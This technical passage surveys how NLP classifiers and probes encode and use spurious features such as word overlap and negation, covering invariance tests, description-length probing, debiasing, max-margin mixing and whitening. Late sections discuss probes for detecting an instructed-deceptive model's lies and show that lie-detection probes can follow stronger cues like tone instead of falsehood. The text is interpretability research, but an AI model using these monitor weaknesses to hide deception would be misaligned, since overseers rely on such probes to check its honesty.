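An irrelevant feature is easy to test by changing it and checking whether the prediction changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test. The test doesn't work for a feature that is needed but not enough, such as the word "not", because removing it should change the prediction. The alternative is to collect examples that share the feature but have different labels. HANS does this for word overlap, using sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

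Joshi and colleagues showed in 2022 how much the result depends on the examples. They trained two models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS and on MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The figures are percentages correct:

| | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
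| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large seems to rely heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on MultiNLI. The results differ because changing the label while keeping the overlap fixed requires changing something else in the sentences. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") and adverbs like "probably". A model may fail on these because it relies on overlap or because it never learned how the construction affects the meaning.

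Unfamiliar grammar can't be the whole explanation, because it would also cause the models to miss some entailments, and nearly all their errors are false predictions of entailment. They seem to rely on word overlap when they can't parse the sentence. The MultiNLI figure may also overstate how well the models understand sentences, since those pairs can contain other cues to the label, such as negation words.

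Results from later tests on large language models vary just as much. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, prompted models without training them on the task. GPT-4 correctly classified 100% of the HANS non-entailments whose hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, 73.5% of those whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and 80% of those whose hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. In all three groups, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so word overlap alone doesn't explain the differences. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered LLaMA2-70B's accuracy on the rearranged non-entailments from 40.7% to 3.6%.

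They also appended irrelevant truths with a negation word, such as "and green is not red", to MultiNLI hypotheses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Repeated truths without negation, such as "and red is red", lowered it to 67.4%. Much of the drop may therefore come from the odd additions rather than from negation.

Fine-tuned models still do much worse on HANS non-entailments than on MultiNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MultiNLI. Both scored between 92% and 93.3% on MultiNLI, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on the HANS examples. The low scores could come from reliance on word overlap or from trouble with the grammar, and we can't tell which without results on matched high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI.

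A model can also rely too little on a feature it needs. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated the questions. Each model repeated between 37% and 71% of its initially correct answers after the negation, for example giving "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated about 40%, yet it scored 100% in *Not What You Meant* (2026), which tests whether models can apply a specified interpretation of negation to sets of logical rules. Evidently, a model can handle negation in a formal problem and still fail to handle it in some ordinary questions.

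### Deleting a feature or learning its effect

The director's name does not determine the sentiment of a review. Deleting it may lower accuracy on data with the same correlation between name and sentiment, but the classifier loses no information that it should use. Deleting "not" removes a word that can determine the sentiment.

The same applies inside a model. Yoon and colleagues averaged the change that negation causes in Gemma 3-12B's activations, then subtracted that average from the activations for negated questions the model had handled correctly. In up to 48.6% of cases, the model went back to the answer it had given without the "not". Joshi and colleagues found that erasing word overlap from RoBERTa's activations lowered its accuracy on the task, while erasing "!!" did little damage.

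Removing gender information may be the right goal, but it is hard to do by editing words. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and pronouns from the biographies, but some of the bias remained because other words served as proxies for gender.

Bansal and Sharma propose a middle course for needed features, which is to give each feature the effect that it really has. Their example is a score such as "8/10" in a film review. It can mislead a classifier when the text is plainly negative, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They estimate the feature's average effect τ on the correct label, with the rest of the text unchanged, and penalise the classifier f for deviating from it:

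training loss = ordinary classification loss + λ × ( f(text with feature) − f(text without feature) − τ )²

They suggest setting τ to zero, which defines the feature as irrelevant, in cases like gender where fairness requires it. Otherwise, estimating τ requires similar texts with and without the feature, and such pairs are scarce when the correlation is strong.

A single average effect works well for "8/10", which nearly always raises the sentiment, but not for negation. In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, changing "is" to "isn't" lowers the sentiment of sentences with "great" and raises that of sentences with "disappointing" by the same amount, so the average effect, τ, is zero. The penalty would then push the classifier to ignore negation, even though every label in the grammar depends on it.

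## Encoding a feature and using it

Three claims about a nuisance feature are easy to confuse: that the activations contain it, that the last layer uses it, and that the prediction changes when the feature changes. A successful probe is evidence only that the activations contain the feature.

The last layer computes the score s = w · z + b, where z is the activation vector. Let v be the change in z when the nuisance changes and the rest of the text stays the same. The activations respond to the nuisance if v isn't zero, but the last layer uses it only if w · v, the resulting change in the score, isn't zero. The predicted label changes only if this shift moves the score across zero.

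In the earlier toy example, with contradiction on the first axis and negation on the second, an edit that adds a negation word but keeps the meaning changes the activations by v = (0, 2). The effect depends on the weights:

| Weights | Change in score | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | None |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | None if the first axis is at +1 or −1 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | The prediction always follows the negation word |

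A probe can detect the negation word perfectly in all three cases, because the second axis records it. With weights (1, 0), however, the last layer doesn't use that axis, so the negation word never changes the prediction.

With weights (1, 0.5), the classifier gets every clear case right. But suppose the encoder places a subtler contradiction at 0.3 on the first axis. If the text has no negation word, it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the classifier misses the contradiction. Training tends to produce weights like these even when the first axis is enough, because they widen the margin between the two classes. Klein points out that the problem can't be detected from accuracy on clear cases, because if T and N are each 0 or 1, the scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every positive example above every negative one.

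Looking at the weights one by one can also mislead. Suppose the encoder stores T − N on the first axis and N on the second. With weights (1, 1), the score is (T − N) + N = T. The second axis has a large weight, but changing N doesn't change the score.

### What the encoder stores without needing it

Most encoders learn to predict words from their context before training on labelled examples for the main task. Negation, tense and many other features help with this prediction, so pretraining can lead an encoder to represent them whether or not the main task requires them.

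In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested how much information about a linguistic property remains in a sentence encoder trained on a task that doesn't need it. They selected the MultiNLI pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a classifier label the pairs. They trained encoders on this set and on an equally large random sample of MultiNLI, then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. For one encoder, a recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training. They repeated the test with singular subjects and singular objects. Across four encoders and three properties, holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

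Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When the same recurrent network started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. As with the pretrained vectors, accuracy depended little on whether tense had varied in training.

They found the same in an artificial task, where pretraining could not explain the result. The inputs were strings of letters, and a premise entailed a hypothesis if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, so it had no connection to the label. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller encoders solved the task equally well but stored less information about the "c", so spare capacity seems to be part of why encoders keep irrelevant information.

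These encoders are older and simpler than BERT, and the tense filter's labels matched the standard ones for only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. More importantly, the properties in these tests were constant or random, so the results may not apply to an irrelevant property that correlates with the label. Training may strengthen such a property because it helps predict the label.

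### How fine-tuning moves a spurious word

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained encoder further on labelled data, together with a new last layer. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, examined how fine-tuning changes a model's treatment of words that happen to accompany a label. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict the sentiment.

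To see how the encoder represented a word, they fed it the word alone, averaged the outputs of its final layer, and looked for the words with the most similar vectors. These are some of the nearest neighbours:

| Word | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, online | baffled, flawed, disappointing |
| book | cook, store, library | benefited, perfect, remarkable |

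They also measured the change with a reference classifier, trained on unfiltered reviews, that rated the sentiment of each word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. For "movie", the predicted probability changed by an average of 67.4 percentage points after fine-tuning on filtered reviews, but only 0.09 points after fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews. For "film", which had no artificial correlation with the label, the change was only 0.03 points even in the filtered case, although "film" was one of the closest neighbours of "movie" before fine-tuning.

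The same thing happens with naturally occurring correlations. Chew and colleagues found that in a set of film reviews, the neighbours of "spielberg" changed from similar names, such as "spiegel" and "rosenberg", to words like "exquisite" and "remarkable". In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, "Canada" moved from near "Spain" and "Australia" to near "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous".

These neighbours don't necessarily show a loss of meaning. The inputs are single words, and a fine-tuned encoder can be expected to group inputs by their predicted label. The move of "movie" towards "disappointing" may partly reflect the fact that the classifier treats "movie" as a negative word.

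The accuracy figures help distinguish what the activations encode from what the classifier uses. The fine-tuned classifier was 95.7% accurate on reviews filtered like its training data, but only 53.3% accurate on unfiltered reviews that contained "book" or "movie". When Chew and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the last layer on the filtered reviews, accuracy on the unfiltered ones was 77.3%. A classifier trained on unfiltered reviews reached 95.6%. So the last layer can learn to use the spurious words from the pretrained activations alone, but fine-tuning the encoder makes the problem much worse. Fine-tuning doesn't erase the sentiment information, though, since retraining only the fine-tuned classifier's last layer on unfiltered reviews raised accuracy to 88.9%.

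### Accuracy and description length

A probe's accuracy is the simplest measure of extractability, but it doesn't measure how difficult the probe was to train. Probes for two properties can both reach 95% accuracy even if one needs only a handful of training examples and the other needs thousands.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating the probe as a way of compressing labels. Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

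They have no trained model at first, so Alice sends a small block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, larger block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is the description length, and the compression is

C = (bits needed without a model) / (description length) = n log₂ K / L

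for n examples, K possible labels and a description length of L. A useless probe gives a compression of about 1, and higher values mean that the property is easier to extract.

In an invented example, 1,000 binary labels take 1,000 bits to encode without a model. If a probe is useless for the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 labels take about 137 bits. The total is 237 bits, a compression of 4.2. A second probe that reaches the same final accuracy but is useless for the first 500 labels brings the total to 576 bits, a compression of 1.7.

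Voita and Titov show that a probe's accuracy can be a misleading measure of how easily a feature can be extracted. They trained some probes on an older encoder, ELMo, to predict each word's part of speech, and others to predict a tag assigned to each word at random. At the encoder's lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7% for the real parts of speech and 96.3% for the random tags, which a probe can only memorise. But the real parts of speech were easier to extract when measured by the data needed to send them, which was 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random tags.

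Compression also depends on the amount of probing data, because a larger dataset leaves more labels that can be encoded in few bits once the probe is good. Compression is therefore best for comparing models on the same data.

### Debiasing can make the bias easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that classifiers that rely less on a bias often encode more information about it.

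They studied methods that use a second, weaker model to find the bias. The weak model might be a very small version of BERT, or it might be given only the hypothesis. Its predictions then determine how much each training example counts when the main model is trained. In one of these methods, debiased focal loss, each example's loss has the weight (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels the bias doesn't predict.

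Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on MultiNLI with eight variants of such methods. They then probed its activations for full word overlap between hypothesis and premise. The last column gives the model's accuracy on the HANS non-entailments with full overlap, where relying on the bias leads to the wrong answer:

| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
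| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned normally | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Debiased, eight variants | 3.6 to 4.9 | 90.9% to 93.6% | 53.2% to 75.3% |

Pretraining encodes some of the overlap, normal fine-tuning makes it considerably easier to extract, and all eight debiasing variants make it easier still, even though the predictions become less biased. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised the compression. The change seems to be specific to the bias, because other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, were about as accessible in the debiased models as in the normal one, with differences mostly within the noise.

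The result isn't universal. On SNLI, two of the methods made overlap slightly harder to extract than normal fine-tuning did and still improved accuracy on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov also computed the correlation between robustness and extractability for seven combinations of dataset and bias. It was positive for six and negative for the seventh, negation words on MultiNLI. But each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant by itself at the 5% level. The data therefore show that a model can become much more robust without storing less of the bias, but not that more robust models generally store more of it.

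### Why a needed feature stays in the activations

Joshi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing irrelevant features from needed ones. To classify reviews correctly, a model has to distinguish "good" from "not good", so its activations must represent the combination. A probe that can detect "not good" can also detect "not". Breaking the correlation between "not" and the label doesn't change this, because the model still needs the word. It doesn't need "!!", so once "!!" stops predicting the label, training no longer favours keeping it prominent.

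They first tested the idea on sequences of ten integers. In one version, the label is 1 if the first two integers are identical, whether or not the sequence contains a 2. In the other version, the presence of a 2 reverses the label, so the network must check for it to solve the task. They made datasets with different correlations between the 2 and the label, trained a small recurrent network on each, and measured the compression for the presence of a 2.

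The irrelevant 2 became harder to extract as the correlation weakened, but the needed 2 remained easy to extract at every correlation strength. This included κ = 0.5, where the needed 2 doesn't predict the label by itself, just as "isn't" doesn't in Eisenstein's balanced grammar.

They then trained RoBERTa-large on versions of MultiNLI and measured the compression for two needed features and for the artificial "!!":

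| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

Subsampling discards examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. Product of experts combines the main model's predictions with those of a weak model during training, so the main model has to learn only what the weak one can't.

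None of the methods made overlap or negation harder to extract. Subsampling and group DRO, which both use the group labels directly, reduced the compression for "!!" by more than two thirds, while the two methods that rely on a weak model hardly changed it. Even after subsampling, a probe could detect "!!" with 97.7% accuracy, so the feature became less prominent but didn't disappear. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that subsampling did almost nothing.

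This explains well why overlap stays in the activations, but less well why it becomes easier to extract. Perhaps the debiasing methods push the model towards hard examples that it can solve only by representing overlap together with word order, which would make overlap more prominent. The experiments don't test this.

### Finding out whether a model uses what it stores

The direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT's original task of predicting words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property. They then checked how well BERT predicted words from what was left.

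A probe identified coarse parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop was due to the information in the deleted directions. A probe also detected whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal.

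The phrase result applies to the end of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them by the time it predicts the word. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's pretraining, removing information about phrase starts did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

If removing a feature has no effect, another possible reason is that the removal failed. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the same procedure to models that decide whether one sentence entails another. Removing the entailment label from the activations mostly didn't affect the models' accuracy, although a model can hardly solve the task without information about the answer. The procedure probably deleted too little of this information because the activations stored it redundantly.

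Recent experiments on large language models also show a gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a learned set, here of 16,384 "features". They ranked these features by how closely their directions align with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in each affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

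Removing 16 features that were high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the output, so their larger effect isn't surprising. The ranking by alignment also ignores whether a feature is active, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by both alignment and activity, removal changed 17.6% of the answers. Part of the gap therefore comes from considering the probe's weights but not the activations they apply to.

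Another common test is steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that a linear probe could read an experimental condition from Gemma's activations, but steering along the corresponding direction didn't control the model's numerical answers. Results can also differ between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that linear methods could recover a concept's broader category in all four models tested. Editing this information affected word predictions fairly strongly in two Llama models but only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

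In other cases, a language model both stores an irrelevant feature and uses it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested whether models can judge an argument's logical validity without being swayed by how plausible its conclusion is. The models stored validity and plausibility in closely aligned directions, and steering along the plausibility direction changed their judgements of validity. The more closely the two directions aligned in a model, the more its judgements depended on plausibility. When they answered immediately, all ten models showed some dependence, from 0.063 to 0.418, where 0 means none. When they reasoned step by step first, the values fell to between −0.006 and 0.147, and every model judged at least 89% of the arguments correctly.

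## Why a linear classifier relies on a feature it does not need

A probe may rely on a feature that is correlated with its target because doing so improves its accuracy. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out, for example, that a probe for grammatical category can do well by recognising individual words.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a linear probe can give weight to a second feature even when the right feature alone classifies every training example correctly. After the probe has classified all the examples correctly, training keeps pushing the decision boundary away from the closest ones, and a correlated feature can help increase that distance.

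### Why a second feature can widen the margin

If a linear classifier gives an example the score s = w · z + b, the example is |s| / ‖w‖ from the decision boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The margin is the smallest of these distances in the training data, and the examples at that distance are the margin points. The max-margin classifier classifies every training example correctly with the largest possible margin.

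Ordinary training approaches this classifier indirectly. The usual logistic loss for a correctly classified example is log(1 + e^(−|s|)), which shrinks as the score s grows in magnitude but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the length of the weight vector. Soon almost all of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin direction, but only in the limit of infinite training.

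Kumar and colleagues' result, their Lemma 3.1, is about a max-margin probe for the nuisance. It makes four assumptions:

- The encoder is frozen, and its activations divide cleanly into task entries and nuisance entries.
- The nuisance entries alone separate the two nuisance labels perfectly.
- At the margin points of the best clean probe, which uses only the nuisance entries, the task entries also separate the nuisance labels.
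- The activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no constant b.

Under these assumptions, the max-margin probe always gives some weight to the task entries. The first two assumptions favor a clean probe as much as possible. The third introduces the spurious correlation, and it only has to hold at the margin points, which may be a handful of examples.

For the proof, take the best clean probe and scale its weights so that the margin points have a score of 1 in the correct direction. Then tilt the weight vector by a small angle θ towards the task entries without changing its length. The score of a margin point becomes

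cos θ + c · sin θ

where c is positive because the task entries point the right way at these examples. For a small angle, cos θ falls short of 1 by only about θ²/2, while the other term adds about cθ. The gain is therefore larger than the loss if the angle is small enough. The tilt may lower the scores of some other examples, but those scores were above 1 to begin with, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. Every example now scores above 1 with weights of the same length, so the margin has grown. No clean probe can match it, and the max-margin probe must therefore use the task entries.

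### An example with four points

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, (task, nuisance), and a probe must predict the nuisance label. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the negative examples are their negations, (−1, −1) and (1, −3).

The clean probe has weights (0, 1). It classifies all four points correctly, and they lie at distances 1, 3, 1 and 3 from its decision boundary, so its margin is 1. A probe with weights (1, 1) gives both positive points a score of 2 and both negative points a score of −2. Its weight vector has length √2, so all four points lie 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 from its boundary. This is the largest possible margin, so the max-margin probe gives the nuisance coordinate as much weight as the task coordinate.

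The task and nuisance labels agree on only two of the four points, so κ is 0.5, and the task coordinate alone predicts the nuisance label no better than chance. The probe still uses the task coordinate because its sign matches the nuisance label at the two points where the clean probe has the smallest margin. A new text at (−1, 0.5) has a positive nuisance value, but the mixed probe gives it a score of −0.5 and misclassifies it. Removing the direction found by this probe would also remove part of the task feature.

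The lemma guarantees that the weight isn't zero, but not that it is large. In the example, the weight depends on how far the second positive point is from the clean boundary:

| Second positive point | Task weight ÷ nuisance weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.5 | 1.34 |
| (−1, 3) | 1 | 1.41 |

In the first row, all four points are margin points of the clean probe, and the task coordinate can't separate them, so the clean probe is the best one. Kumar and colleagues proved that whenever the nuisance feature is a single number, the probe mixes the features if and only if the third assumption is true. Minority examples therefore protect against mixing only if they lie close to the clean boundary, however many there are.

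The third assumption is easier to satisfy in real activations because they have hundreds of entries. Some direction among hundreds of task entries can usually separate a few margin points, whether or not the labels are correlated. The classifier therefore almost inevitably puts non-zero weight on the task entries. The correlation makes that weight more likely to line up with the task feature than with chance differences between a few texts.

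### The same result for the main task

The proof also works with the roles reversed. When the task entries alone classify every example correctly, the max-margin classifier for the main task still uses the nuisance entries if they also separate the main-task labels at the margin points of the best clean classifier.

In contradiction detection, this could happen if the contradictions with a negation word were subtle and those without one were blatant. In (task, nuisance) coordinates, the subtle contradictions might be at (1, 1) and the blatant ones at (3, −1), with non-contradictions at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The max-margin weights are again (1, 1). The classifier gets every training example right but can miss a subtle contradiction that has no negation word, as can the earlier one with weights (1, 0.5).

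Both versions of the lemma assume that the encoder is frozen and that it keeps the two features in separate entries. Fine-tuning violates the first assumption, and the overlap that Klein measured between food and service violates the second. Neither violation makes a clean classifier easier to learn, but we can't use the lemma to predict how much mixing to expect in those cases.

### The preference for directions with high variance

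In the proof, the benefit of tilting the weights is proportional to c, which is larger if the correlated feature has larger values. The scale of a feature therefore affects how much a classifier uses it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) works out this effect for activations with any number of dimensions.

They start from the standard form of the max-margin problem, which is to find the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction:

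minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ (w · zᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1, and the activations are centred on zero. Next, they describe the activations along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let λₖ be the variance along direction k. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives the whitened coordinates, which all have a variance of 1. To keep the scores the same, the weights have to grow by the same factor:

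uₖ = zₖ / √λₖ  and  vₖ = √λₖ · wₖ

The score is now the sum of the terms vₖuₖ. Since each uₖ has a variance of 1, the size of vₖ measures how much direction k contributes to the variation in the score. The quantity to minimise becomes

‖w‖² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

The penalty for a given contribution to the score is lower along directions with higher variance. If the nuisance direction has a variance of 100 and the task direction a variance of 1, the same contribution adds 100 times as much penalty along the task direction. A classifier that minimises the total penalty will therefore tend to use the nuisance direction wherever it gives the right label, and use the task direction only for the examples where it gives the wrong one.

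The bias can also arise when the data aren't perfectly separable, because many probes are trained with a penalty τ‖w‖² on the weights. This penalty equals τ times the same sum, so it is again larger for directions with low variance. Testing the probe on data from the same source may not reveal a problem. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss for high-dimensional regression, which implies that such reliance can improve performance on data like the training set.

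### What whitening changes

Whitening means training the classifier on the coordinates uₖ instead of the original activations. The penalty is then v₁² + v₂² + …, which is the same in every direction for a weight vector of a given length. Whitening doesn't require labels for the nuisance or knowledge that a spurious correlation exists. Scaling each entry of the activations to unit variance is not enough, because the entries remain correlated and some directions still have much more variance than others.

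Holstege and colleagues show that the whitened problem is equivalent to minimising the average squared score while keeping every score at 1 or more in the correct direction. Whitening therefore penalises classifying an example more confidently than necessary, which a large nuisance feature tends to cause on the majority examples.

Whitening does not remove the mixing in the four-point example. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give every point a score of 1 in the correct direction, the lowest the constraint allows, so they also solve the whitened problem. The probe still weights the task and nuisance coordinates equally. The margin effect and the variance effect are therefore separate, and correcting one may not correct the other.

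Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on synthetic data in which the nuisance agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 50% of the test examples. One coordinate encoded the label with a small random error, another the nuisance at five times the scale, and the rest were noise. Without whitening, logistic regression relied heavily on the nuisance and used the noise coordinates to fit the roughly 100 of 1,000 training examples in which the nuisance disagreed with the label. With whitening, average and worst-group accuracy were almost perfect as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples. Beyond that point, whitening still did much better than no whitening.

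They also derived formulas for the weights in very large datasets with more noise coordinates than examples. With the simulation's settings, the formulas give a weight of about 0.97 on the task coordinate and 0.004 on the nuisance coordinate. Reversing the task feature then changes the score by 1.95, compared with 0.04 for the nuisance feature.

Whitening fails badly in the simulation when there are about as many noise coordinates as examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training data, so dividing by their standard deviation greatly inflates them, and the classifier can use them to memorise labels. Estimating the variances with a correction for small samples avoids most of this problem, and Holstege and colleagues use such an estimate in their main experiments.

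Whitening made no statistically significant difference to worst-group accuracy on text. In this test, BERT was fine-tuned on MultiNLI, with negation words as the nuisance, and a new last layer was trained on its activations. The result was similar for DeBERTa-v3, a newer encoder. On photographs of birds, with the background as the nuisance, whitening had raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Combining whitening with an existing method that drops suspicious entries of the activations lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

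Whitening moved the MultiNLI classifier to directions with much lower variance, but this didn't improve results for the minority groups. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the classifier may need it. Both explanations seem plausible. Whitening only helps if the nuisance feature has more variance than the task feature. If the task feature has more, whitening could remove a useful preference for it.

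### Earlier explanations from neural networks

Earlier research on whole networks described related effects. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for when a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. With logistic loss, an example's influence on training is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its score in the correct direction. This is 0.5 at a score of 0 but only 0.007 at a score of 5, so a network learns little about other features from an example it already classifies confidently using one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved for a simplified network with two coupled features that strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. They proposed penalising large scores instead of large weights. Holstege and colleagues later showed that, for a linear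 classifier, this amounts to whitening. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explained why larger models can do worse on minority groups. A model large enough to fit every example can use the nuisance for the majority and memorise the exceptions, which takes smaller weights than using a noisy task feature and memorising all of its errors. In their simulation with κ = 0.9, a fairly small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models.

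### Which of two features a classifier follows

If two features predict the label equally well in training, testing the classifier on texts where they disagree shows which one it learned. In 2026, researchers ran this test on a large scale with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In one case, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It classified these texts by language rather than by whether they were code.

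The researchers used 37 features, ranging from a planted random string to tone, argument structure and lying. A language model wrote passages on shared topics, and another checked that each passage had the intended features. Of the possible pairs of features, 663 were usable. The researchers trained on each pair in both orientations, for example on Spanish code against English prose and then on English code against Spanish prose. This made 1,326 contests for each type of classifier. The types included a fully fine-tuned model and a linear probe on the original model's activations, averaged over the passage.

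The result of each contest is the classifier's average preference for feature A over feature B on the two held-out combinations, measured in log-odds. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The researchers then gave each feature a single strength score, much like a chess rating, so that

preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

To test the scores, they left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the rest and predicted which feature the classifier would follow. The prediction was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The rankings were similar in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. The strengths for probes and for fine-tuning agreed less well with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

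Features visible throughout the passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. When lying was tested against emotional tone, one test passage was flat in tone and completely false, claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier relied on the tone. This is a concern for lie-detection probes, because their training data may contain a stronger feature that happens to accompany the lies.

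Making the weaker feature more blatant, for instance by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, hardly affected the probes. They shifted by 0.22 nats on average, compared with gaps of 5 to 20 nats in clear contests, and only one of the 663 probe contests changed its outcome. Fine-tuned models shifted by 3.7 nats on average, which was enough to reverse 58% of the near-ties but not the clear contests. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning gave more weight to all the safety-related features, especially harmful advice, but the probes changed less.

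AI agents carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers estimated a chance of around 80% that the overall picture is right, and thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong. The passages are synthetic, and a perfect correlation is stronger than most real ones. The ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because results agree closely across models, but the passages all came from the same pipeline.

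### Why the probe follows the larger feature

For probes, a feature's strength depends mostly on how much it changes the average activations, and a short calculation explains why. Let δ_A be the difference between the average activations of texts with and without feature A, and let δ_B be the same for B. Suppose that the two effects simply add up. If the training data contains only texts with both features or neither, the averages of the two classes differ by δ_A + δ_B, and a strongly regularised probe has weights in roughly that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a text with A but not B then gets the score

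½ (δ_A − δ_B) · (δ_A + δ_B) = ½ (‖δ_A‖² − ‖δ_B‖²)

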